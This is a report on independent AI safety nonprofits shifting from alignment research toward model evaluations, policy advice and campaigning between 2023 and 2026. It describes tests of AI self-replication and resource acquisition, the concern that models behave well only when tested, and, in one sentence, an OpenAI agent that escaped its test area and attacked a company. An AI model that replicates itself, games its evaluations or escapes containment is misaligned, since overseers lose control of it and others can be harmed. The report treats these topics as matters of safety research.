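# The shift of independent AI safety nonprofits toward evaluations and policy work, 2023–2026

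## What independent alignment nonprofits did before 2023, and what counts as a shift

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train a modern system by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule. The network can therefore score well for reasons its developers did not have in mind. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (Thomas and Eli, 2022) gives an example from David Krueger's laboratory at the University of Cambridge. Researchers trained an agent to find a piece of cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they put the cheese somewhere else, the agent still went to the top right corner. This error is harmless in a maze, but alignment researchers worry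 that a far more capable system could learn a wrong goal in the same way and pursue it competently before anyone noticed or could correct it.

A small number of independent groups, most of them nonprofits funded by donations, have worked on this problem outside the AI companies. Between 2023 and 2026, such groups put much of their effort into testing particular AI models, advising governments and campaigning in public, and alignment research became a smaller share of their work. At the end of 2024, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), an index of active research programmes, described an "AI governance pivot" as already well under way. It added that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours now ranked governance research as its top recommended career, replacing technical safety, which had held that place for four years.

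### Six groups at the end of 2022

Thomas and Eli's overview is also a usable record of what these groups were doing before the shift. They spent about 75 hours on it and last revised it in October 2022. The descriptions below rely on it, so they are the best guesses of well-informed outsiders, and the groups did not endorse them. Conjecture was a company, but this section includes it because some of its people later moved into policy and campaigning.

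| Group | Started | Main work in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | about 2005 | Mathematics of goals, agency and optimisation |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | April 2021 | Getting a model to report what it knows |
| Redwood Research | by September 2021 | Training a language model never to show a forbidden behaviour |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) | about March 2022 | Benchmarks, competitions and courses to draw machine-learning researchers into safety |
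| Fund for Alignment Research (now FAR AI) | July 2022 | Engineering support for research that outsiders lead |
| Conjecture | March 2022 | The inner workings and theory of language models |

These organizations were small, ranging from three researchers at ARC to about 20 people at Conjecture, and five of the six were less than two years old. Only MIRI had a long history. It supported researchers who each followed their own direction, in the hope that one would find something.

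The field in 2022 already included applied research as well as theory. Thomas and Eli class MIRI and ARC as mostly conceptual, and Redwood and Conjecture as mostly applied. Redwood's main project, for instance, was to train a language model to continue stories so that, with extreme reliability, nobody in them gets hurt. The stories were a test case for a method that Redwood wanted to use one day to keep a powerful system from ever doing some specified terrible thing.

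These groups did hardly any political work. MIRI thought technical alignment was very hard and policy solutions were even more hopeless. Conjecture's founders at first dismissed the idea that coordination was tractable. Political work seems absent partly because the overview covers only technical work, and separate governance institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI already existed. But the views of MIRI and Conjecture are on record, and both groups later changed them.

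### The activities

Foundational research seeks a general solution to alignment by studying the theory of agents, of learning or of the inner workings of models. One example is ARC's main problem, which it described in its first technical report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in December 2021. ARC imagined a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show after a given sequence of actions, and a planner that picks the sequence whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening. The prediction model then has information about the tampering that the people looking at the footage lack.

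ARC wanted to train a second component, a "reporter", to answer questions about what the predictor knows. If it were trained on questions that people have already answered, a reporter that works out what a human watching the footage would believe would score as well as one that reports the predictor's knowledge. The two give the same answers wherever the human is right, but different answers when someone has tampered with the cameras, which is when the reporter is needed. Thomas and Eli note that ordinary training tends to favour imitating the human, because a human is simpler to model than the AI. A solution would apply to any model built this way, but Thomas was not sure that one exists, even in theory.

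An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do (its capabilities) or tends to do (its propensities), meant to inform a decision about that model. ARC also had an evaluations project, run by Beth Barnes, which became known as ARC Evals. It began as an attempt to build a dataset for measuring how close a model is to being able to seek power. On an early version of its website, ARC Evals described its test for "autonomous replication", the ability of an AI to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself.

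Staff placed a model in a loop that repeatedly asked it for a next action, gave it the means to run code on a remote server and control a browser, and set it a task, such as installing the best open-source language model it could get. They carried out the actions that were safe and legal and gave the model the results. When an action could do real harm, they simulated the result. For example, an email that the model addressed to a stranger went to a researcher, who replied according to the experiment's instructions. Staff then looked at where the model had got stuck, changed the prompt slightly and tried again. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps. The team warned that these failures were weak reassurance, because it had not yet fine-tuned the models to overcome their weaknesses.

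Such a test yields a statement about one model at one date. That can be very useful to a regulator or a company deciding whether to release the model, but it does not make any model safer by itself. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists the alignment problems that evaluation could help with as "none; a barometer for risk". Benchmarks are closely related to these tests. CAIS ran a competition to detect trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave on a few special inputs. The competition falls outside the definition because it scored detection methods, and no decision about any particular model depended on it.

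Policy advice covers research, briefings and drafting for governments, regulators or standards bodies. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in December 2023, gave such advice alongside its testing almost from the start. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes a June 2023 reply to a US government request for comment on AI accountability and written Senate testimony from September 2026 by its president, Chris Painter.

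Public campaigning is work to change what the public and legislators believe or demand about AI. Examples include two manifestos from 2024, *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI and *The Compendium* by Conjecture. Campaigning differs from policy advice partly in its audience and partly because campaigners try to make people want an answer, whereas an agency that requests comments already wants one.

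Technical governance is technical work that serves regulation or treaties. For example, if two governments agree that neither will train a model above a certain size, each needs a way to check what the other's AI chips are doing, preferably without seeing the model. Designing that check takes work in hardware and cryptography, but even a perfect design would not help solve the alignment problem.

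Interpretability, the study of what a trained network is computing, does not fit neatly into any one of these. Conjecture pursued it as basic theory rather than as a safety test. Its researchers proposed that the natural unit of a network might be a geometric region they called a polytope, instead of the single neuron, which often responds to several unrelated things. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) called the idea's current practical use "negligible". But the same family of methods can also be used to search a model for signs of deception before its release, and the 2024 review lists auditing for deception among the purposes of interpretability.

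It makes sense to sort interpretability projects by what they are meant to produce. A claim about how networks in general represent things is foundational research, while a finding that a particular model conceals something, delivered to whoever must decide about that model, is an evaluation. A group can therefore move from foundational research to evaluations with the same staff and tools while still calling its work interpretability, so a count of "interpretability researchers" will not show the change.

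### Pivot, spin-out, entry and closure

The AI safety workforce more than doubled between 2022 and 2025, so foundational research could have lost share even if no theorist had left it. Explaining the shift therefore requires first knowing which of several changes happened.

In a pivot, an existing group changes its main activity. MIRI is the clearest case. In October 2022 it saw even less hope in policy than in technical work, but two years later *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* stated that "MIRI is a policy org now". An explanation of a pivot has to cover what the group's leaders believed before, what they came to believe, and whether money or staff would have forced the change anyway.

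A spin-out is a different kind of event. ARC Evals had its own leader and, by its own account, worked largely in isolation from the rest of ARC. It announced its departure in September 2023 and became a separate nonprofit in December. This added an evaluation organisation to the field, but its staff kept doing the same work. An account of this case has to explain why the project later grew so much faster than its host.

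Another kind of shift is entry, where people found a new group to do evaluations or policy work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, began in 2023. Lost faith in alignment theory cannot explain entry by founders who never had that faith. They needed a funder and someone who wanted the results. But if a new group hires its staff away from theory groups, many individuals have pivoted too, and one has to follow their careers to see it.

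Closures also lower the share of foundational work, just as pivots do. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where a few researchers worked with DeepMind on mathematical models of an AI's incentives, closed in 2024. An institute can close because its host withdraws support or a grant ends, even if no one has changed their mind about the value of the research, so a closure is weak evidence about what researchers believe.

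Telling these apart from the public record is hard. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, the 2023 forerunner of the 2024 index, said that the field had almost no common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why, what is renamed". Organisations often announce new research programmes but rarely announce that they have ended one. Conjecture's retrospective is an exception. It reports that the company had come round to working on coordination, but the evidence it gives is mostly about other alignment laboratories being more willing to cooperate than expected, and about arguing the case to machine-learning researchers. None of this involves governments, so some care is needed before counting it as an early turn to policy.

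### Money and access

Independence in this field means not belonging to an AI company or a government. Independent groups still need money, and most of it comes from donors. Single gifts can be very large. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, records $22.7 million from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026 in its donor list, *Funders*. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

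Donors can steer research without giving instructions. Conjecture spent a few months of 2022 making its research easier for funders to understand, and later concluded that this had slowed the research down. It had tried to avoid this dependence by setting up as a for-profit company whose founders kept full control. When it introduced itself in April 2022, it said that a company with products could raise investment quickly and still be free to expand alignment research. But it then relied on investors instead of donors, and one of those it named was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed that November.

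The nonprofits also depend on access to models, though some activities require it more than others. ARC could work on its camera problem without any company's permission, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's consent. ARC Evals had partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI from its early days, and the need for access has grown since. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic went further in October 2026, when it began giving a METR team employee-like access, an arrangement called embedded evaluation.

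Companies attach conditions to outside assessments. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic held the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

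The financial separation is clearer. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess. METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it large amounts of free model usage. Personal ties are harder to rule out in a field this small. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that a lead outside investigator of an incident at OpenAI was married to Paul Christiano, who ran ARC when it housed the evaluation project and had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

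## The groups that took up policy advice and public campaigning

Unlike MIRI, which became a policy organisation, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took up political work while continuing its original research. Three years after it started, it was still working to draw machine-learning researchers into safety. In spring 2025 its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* listed the winners of SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks. CAIS divided $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences among eight of nearly 100 entries. One of the three top prizes went to Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises that Anthropic and government institutes in the US and UK had already used on leading models.

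The Center for AI Safety's best-known political act was a one-sentence statement, released on 30 May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with the names of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed (Roose, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023), including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was leading AI research at Meta at the time, did not sign, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in risk of extinction* (2023).

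The sentence recommended no measures, so a chief executive could sign it without accepting any particular law. That made it almost useless as policy advice, but it was very effective in campaigning because anyone lobbying a politician could point out that the people building the technology had themselves warned of extinction. Campaigners were still opening with that point in 2026.

### What US charities may spend on lobbying

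Getting a law passed takes lobbying, and US tax law limits how much of it a charity may do. Most American safety nonprofits are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income, and in exchange lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of their work. Congress never defined "substantial", so a charity can opt for a fixed scale instead. It may then spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. At most a quarter of that allowance may go on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity with a budget of $5 million could spend $400,000 on lobbying, including up to $100,000 on public appeals.

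Lobbying in this sense means taking a position on specific legislation. A charity can explain to a senator how AI might cause extinction, or answer an agency's request for comment as METR did in 2023, without using any of its lobbying allowance. It cannot support or oppose a candidate for office. These rules make policy advice much easier for a charity than public campaigning.

A group that wants to lobby more can set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which covers "social welfare" groups. The sister can lobby without limit in pursuit of its purpose. It can also take some part in elections, as long as electioneering is not its main activity, but its donors get no tax deduction. The two bodies may share staff and offices if each pays its own share. CAIS's 501(c)(4) sister is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, operates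 as a 501(c)(4) in the US and as a nonprofit company limited by guarantee in the UK.

### SB 1047

The Action Fund was one of three sponsors of SB 1047, a bill Scott Wiener introduced in the California Senate in February 2024. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that helps shape and promote a bill. SB 1047 applied to models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training such a model, developers would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure they could shut it down completely.

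Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical or biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. The bill would in effect have made tests like those ARC Evals was running a legal requirement.

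Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model.

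Responses to the bill also showed how little the 2023 signatures committed anyone to. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had all signed the same sentence fifteen months earlier. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, but OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules were a matter for the federal government. Anthropic concluded, after the legislature had adopted some of its amendments, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

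Michael Dickens, who reviewed AI safety advocacy for the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities, considers SB 1047 a near-win, which suggests to him that a win is not far off. His view has some support, since Newsom signed a narrower California law, SB 53, a year after vetoing SB 1047. But the veto concerned the bill's basic design, so a second attempt at the same bill might well have been vetoed too.

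### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in 2022, announcing that its purpose was to scale up alignment research. By 2023 Leahy was meeting British policymakers regularly. That October, Miotti and Wasil (2023) argued in *Taking control* that voluntary promises from AI companies would not be enough. They proposed a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI and a global cap on the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. Andrea Miotti listed both Control AI and Conjecture as affiliations on the paper.

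Miotti is the founder and chief executive of ControlAI. Adam Shimi, an independent alignment researcher whom Conjecture named among its early staff, later joined ControlAI as a policy researcher. ControlAI is formally a new entrant, though working there was a career change for both of them.

ControlAI's demands also hardened. In 2023 Miotti wanted to cap the computing power used in training and put advanced AI under international oversight. By 2026 the organisation wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The two positions are perhaps closer than they look, because a low enough cap would also prevent superintelligence.

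Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) explains how the group's work is supposed to reduce risk. Stopping superintelligence would take money, diplomatic influence and political attention, and Miotti argues that no government will commit these unless its leaders really believe in the danger. In late 2024 hardly any leaders had heard of it. ControlAI therefore aims to meet everyone relevant in the democratic process, inform them, ask them to act, and then repeat the cycle. If enough countries come to see superintelligence as a security threat, they can ban it at home and negotiate a treaty modelled on those against nuclear proliferation.

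### Briefing legislators one by one

ControlAI's advisers write to legislators they have never met and brief those who agree to meet. They then ask them to sign a short statement, and later to comment publicly or take some action in parliament. The most detailed figures come from lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three full-time advisers ran the British effort from late 2024, starting with no parliamentary contacts. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures.

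After meeting with ControlAI, about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce fewer than 80 signatures, so more than a third of the total probably came in some other way, such as from politicians who signed by email or before the briefing began. Politicians who accept a meeting about human extinction are also likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the rate may well fall as ControlAI meets with the rest.

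| Country | Supporters of ControlAI's campaign | Briefings |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | More than 125 lawmakers | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 |
| Canada | More than 30 lawmakers | 100 lawmakers in about nine months, by one staff member |
| United States | No total given | 18 members of Congress, and staff of more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months |
| Germany | No total given | Under way, with one staff member as of March 2026 |

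The totals of supporters come from ControlAI's main campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, which also reports that more than 400 lawmakers have been briefed across the four countries. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) independently gave the British total of supporters as more than 125 in late July, so it had changed little since May. ControlAI uses much the same text in every country, and one version of the German *Campaign Statement* includes what Canada should negotiate.

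Signatories of the British statement agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI. Signing does not commit them to supporting a ban, and many politicians could accept the statement while opposing one.

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in Parliament, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligent AI. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would prohibit the development of systems able to cause serious damage to national security by displacing or circumventing the human authorities responsible for it. It would also create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, restrict precursors to such systems, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Three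 days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Pinsent Masons notes that backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

ControlAI briefs legislators one by one, and the weakness of this approach is that it has mostly reached backbenchers and peers. They can sign statements and introduce bills, but ministers decide which bills get parliamentary time. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies, and about one with ControlAI.

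lgonza nevertheless ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Zero Hour, a climate campaign of similar size, needed about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, won 87 MPs in a year, but it began with a sympathetic press and majority support in the polls. Some caution is in order, since lgonza and a co-author belong to a community that ControlAI staff founded, a conflict of interest they disclose. Signatures are also a generous measure. In the same comparison, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign took three and a half years and ended with a binding climate law.

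ControlAI has had more success in getting superintelligence discussed. Two debates in the House of Lords followed its briefings. In March 2026, 11 MPs backed an amendment, drafted with its advice, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency. On 19 November, Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*). Lake is a named supporter on ControlAI's British *Campaign Statement*. But by then an OpenAI agent had escaped its test area and attacked another company, which could have been reason enough for an MP to want a debate without ControlAI's campaign.

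In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own superintelligence ban that September, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI had said it was working with legislators abroad on such bills. Pinsent Masons considered the American bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

### The public side of the campaign

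ControlAI also campaigns among voters. In 2025 it worked with video creators who had more than 20 million subscribers combined, and over 30,000 people used its online tools to contact their lawmakers. This has so far won few supporters in Britain. Subscribers to its mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. The emails may help in other ways, since hearing from constituents gives a legislator a reason to meet with the group.

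Public campaigning has critics within AI safety too. Dickens believes that much past advocacy backfired because it told people how important AI would be, which encouraged them to build it. Dickens proposes that advocates stress AI's dangers instead of its power. A critic on the forum LessWrong accused ControlAI's leaders of persistent deception and of deliberately conflating existential risk with other matters. Miotti answered that they had talked about existential risk consistently for years, citing a 2023 article in *TIME* as an example.

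Private donors fund this work. ControlAI's backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

### Advisers who do not campaign

Campaigners are still a minority among people who work on AI policy. Dickens cites Jason Green-Lowe's rough estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every advocate. That ratio is consistent with the tax rules, which let a charity publish as much policy research as it likes.

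SaferAI, a French nonprofit that began in 2023, works mostly with officials and standards bodies. Its founders wanted AI companies to manage risk as older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, already do. SaferAI has helped draft European technical standards for AI and the European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

SaferAI also rates the leading AI companies on risk management. Its raters look at how a company identifies possible harms, whether it sets a limit on the risk it will accept, what it does to stay under that limit, and who is accountable. In the July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first with 35% and xAI scored 18%, and SaferAI rated no company's risk management better than "weak". The raters work largely from what companies publish, so a company can raise its score by writing a better policy, whether or not its engineers follow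 it. Still, regulators and journalists can use the ratings to compare documents that companies write in different forms, and SaferAI can produce them without access to any model.

Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project after leaving OpenAI in 2024, to forecast how AI would develop. Its best-known work, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and follows a fictional American company month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In one of the story's two endings, the company and the US government keep racing against China, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control. The project presented *AI 2027* as a forecast and did not recommend a policy in it. It still reached politicians, including Vice President JD Vance, who said in May 2025 that he had read it.

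Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, also wrote the 2022 overview of what everyone in technical alignment was doing. Between the two publications, Larsen helped found the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group that has since closed. Within three years, both had moved from surveying alignment research to work aimed at governments and the public.

### Money for elections

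By the autumn of 2026, supporters of AI regulation were also spending on elections, mainly through super PACs. These are political action committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. The supporters were responding to Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in 2025 to discourage politicians from regulating AI. It started with more than $100 million from the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Ron Conway and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

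On 16 October, less than three weeks before the midterm elections, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported new fundraising and spending by pro-safety groups. One committee, Guardrails Alliance, had just announced $1.65 million in new donations and had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Another committee, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave a further $3 million to a super PAC supporting the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047.

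Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by then and had more than $20 million left, but it had received no donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI staff protested. The group had spent $8.2 million to defeat Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

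Hashim concludes that the safety side was now willing to outspend its opponents. The sums above do not establish that, because they mostly compare a few weeks of announcements with more than a year of spending by Leading the Future. They do show that this money is less independent than the nonprofits it supports, since the pro-safety committees drew on Anthropic itself and on employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, donors that METR turns away.

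## The groups that stayed with foundational research

Briefing legislators may allow more time for alignment research, but the research still has to be done. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and CORAL, a small research group, continued their earlier mathematical work. Orthogonal, Timaeus, Simplex and LawZero all started between 2023 and 2025, when people were already moving to evaluations and policy work and foundational research was a shrinking share of the field.

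### ARC: predicting failures that tests miss

After METR left, ARC kept its theory team, which works on a weakness of the kind of testing METR does. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, an evaluator who tries a million inputs will almost certainly miss the failure, but a company that answers a billion requests a day would meet it about once a day. More testing helps only slowly, and it may not help at all if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them. ARC wants to analyse a network's weights, the numbers set during training, to work out how often the network would fail.

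*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's plan. ARC would record each piece of a model's structure as it forms during training. It would turn that record into advice for an estimator, a procedure that calculates how often the finished model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then keep adjusting the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

ARC's rule is that such estimators must never assume that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. Mike illustrates this with the whole numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. The usual method is to average the scores of a random sample. If 520 of 1,000 sampled numbers score +1 and 480 score −1, the estimate is (520 − 480)/1,000, or 0.04.

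An estimator of ARC's kind instead starts by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score gives no information about another's, so its first guess is zero. Checking a thousand numbers changes only the guesses for those numbers, so the new estimate is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. The true average is very close to zero, so ARC's method does much better here. It would do badly if the starting assumption were false. ARC is betting that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a reason that someone could find and feed into the estimator.

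The general conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some estimator that reads the weights will do at least as well as running the network on random inputs, on average over networks with random weights. ARC has an algorithm of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It starts with statistics that describe the centre, spread and finer shape of the inputs, then calculates the same statistics for each layer in turn until it reaches the output. For a given precision, it needs less computation than sampling.

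Safety concerns involve trained networks rather than networks with random weights. Training gives a network structure, which makes the simple assumptions fail. Mike says that ARC does not fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag". ARC would also like to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when someone has tampered with the cameras in its 2021 problem. Mike cannot explain how this would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

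### CORAL and Orthogonal: what an aligned agent would be

CORAL, led by Vanessa Kosoy, seeks a mathematical theory of agents that covers both humans and the AI systems people would want. The theory should define precisely what it means for one agent to be aligned with another and give the conditions a training procedure must meet to produce an aligned agent.

One obstacle is that standard results about learning assume the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A real agent cannot meet that condition, because it is part of the world and smaller than it. Kosoy's approach lets the agent hold a set of probability distributions instead of just one, and choose the action with the best worst case across the set. CORAL tries to prove that such agents still learn to act well when none of their hypotheses describes the world completely.

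Orthogonal, which Tamsin Leake started in 2023, starts by defining the AI's goal. In its main proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval, a person receives a file containing a question, thinks for a fixed time, and saves a file containing an answer. Orthogonal would define the AI's goal by what that person would have written if the question file had held something else. The AI could not improve its score by manipulating people today, because the interval is in the past. But the definition needs a mathematical way to locate the two files inside a model of the whole world, and nobody could compute the hypothetical answer exactly.

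The last step of ARC's plan assumes a well-defined function that scores how good an outcome is, and Mike says ARC has recently spent very little time on it.

### Timaeus: why a network learns one solution and not another

Timaeus, which started in October 2023, studies what determines which solution a model learns when several work equally well in training. In David Krueger's maze, for example, an agent could earn the same reward in training by running to the cheese or to the top right corner. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings give the same behaviour.

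The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how precisely the parameters must be set for the model to work. A toy model with two parameters, u and v, might have an error of u² + v². The settings whose error is below some small amount ε fill a disc with an area proportional to ε, so halving the permitted error halves the area. If the model instead uses only the sum of its parameters, the error is (u + v)², and a rise in u can cancel a fall in v. The good settings then fill a long strip with an area proportional to √ε, and halving the permitted error removes only about 29% of it. In general, the volume of good settings shrinks like ε^λ, so λ is 1 for the disc and ½ for the strip. A lower λ means a simpler solution, because the parameters don't have to be set as precisely to fit the data.

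Wang and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning* how this affects learning. If training worked like Bayesian inference, for large amounts of data it would favour the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where n is the number of training examples and L is the average error per example. Suppose one solution has an error 0.001 lower than another but a λ that is 10 higher. Training would favour the simpler solution up to about 117,000 examples and the more accurate one after that. This trade-off is a reason to expect networks to learn in stages. In a review of its work in 2024, Timaeus reported finding such stages in small language models, including some that did not show up as a drop in error.

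If two solutions have the same error, the one with the lower λ is favored. Wang and Murfet, who both work at Timaeus, used this to influence what a network learns. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of brackets. One algorithm for this task checks that the brackets nest correctly, while another checks only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both classify every training example correctly, but they give different answers for a string such as ")(".

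Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the λ of each algorithm. The examples that affected the two most differently were often strings whose brackets were almost correctly nested or almost equal in number. Retraining with these examples weighted differently changed the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm. Wang and Murfet also sped up or delayed the formation of a circuit that continues patterns from earlier in the text, in a language model with 3 million parameters.

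Their recipe comes from the equation dμ = χ dh, where dh is a small change in the mix of training data, dμ is the resulting change in measurements of the network's internal structure, and the matrix χ records how strongly each measurement responds to each kind of data. Inverting χ, as far as possible, turns a desired internal change into a change in the data. This assumes that ordinary training favors the same solutions as Bayesian inference, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis with some support.

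Developers already align models by choosing training data, and Timaeus expects its work to help them do so more reliably by showing which data produce which internal structures.

Timaeus wrote in its review that it had scaled its methods to models with billions of parameters, which had removed its main concerns about tractability. A later test by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, makes that conclusion look premature. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) intervened on the components of an open model with a billion parameters to establish which ones match brackets. They then measured how steeply the error rises around the parameters of all 144 components, at 154 points during training. Changes in steepness did track changes in how much a component mattered, with a median correlation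 of 0.51.

Most of that correlation came from a trend across the whole model, so it is little evidence about any particular component. Two other geometric measures were more specific. Ji and colleagues also found that the usual method of estimating λ, at its standard settings, moves each weight by several times its own size and changes the model's predictions. The resulting estimate therefore describes the region around a rather different network from the one under study. Timaeus had made its estimates practical to compute for large models, but it is less clear whether they measure the right thing in those models.

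Timaeus grew from four people with $145,000 to eight people with about $2.5 million for 2025. In January 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) recommended $1,557,000 in grants to Timaeus, according to Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025).

### Simplex: what a good predictor has to keep track of

Adam Shai and Paul Riechers founded Simplex, which Filan (2024) introduced as a new organisation in *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*. Computational mechanics is a branch of physics that studies how to predict random processes. Simplex uses it to work out in advance what a network must represent internally to predict text well.

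Suppose a machine has three hidden states. At each step it prints A, B or C and may change state, and an observer sees only the letters. To predict the next letter as well as possible, the observer has to track the probability of each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so they can be drawn as a point in a triangle, and each new letter moves the point. For one such machine, the points the observer can reach form a fractal.

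Shai, Marzen and colleagues calculated this fractal in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, then trained a transformer only on strings of letters. They found the same fractal in the network's internal activity. The result is striking because nothing in the strings resembles a fractal and the theory had specified the shape beforehand.

In a July 2025 progress report, Simplex (2025) then examined how a transformer does this. An ideal observer updates its probabilities one letter at a time, but a transformer's attention mechanism processes all the earlier letters in parallel. Simplex calculated the best a single attention layer could do by adding up separate contributions from earlier letters. The answer was a distorted version of the fractal, and Simplex found something close to it partway through the network, with some deviations it could not yet fully explain.

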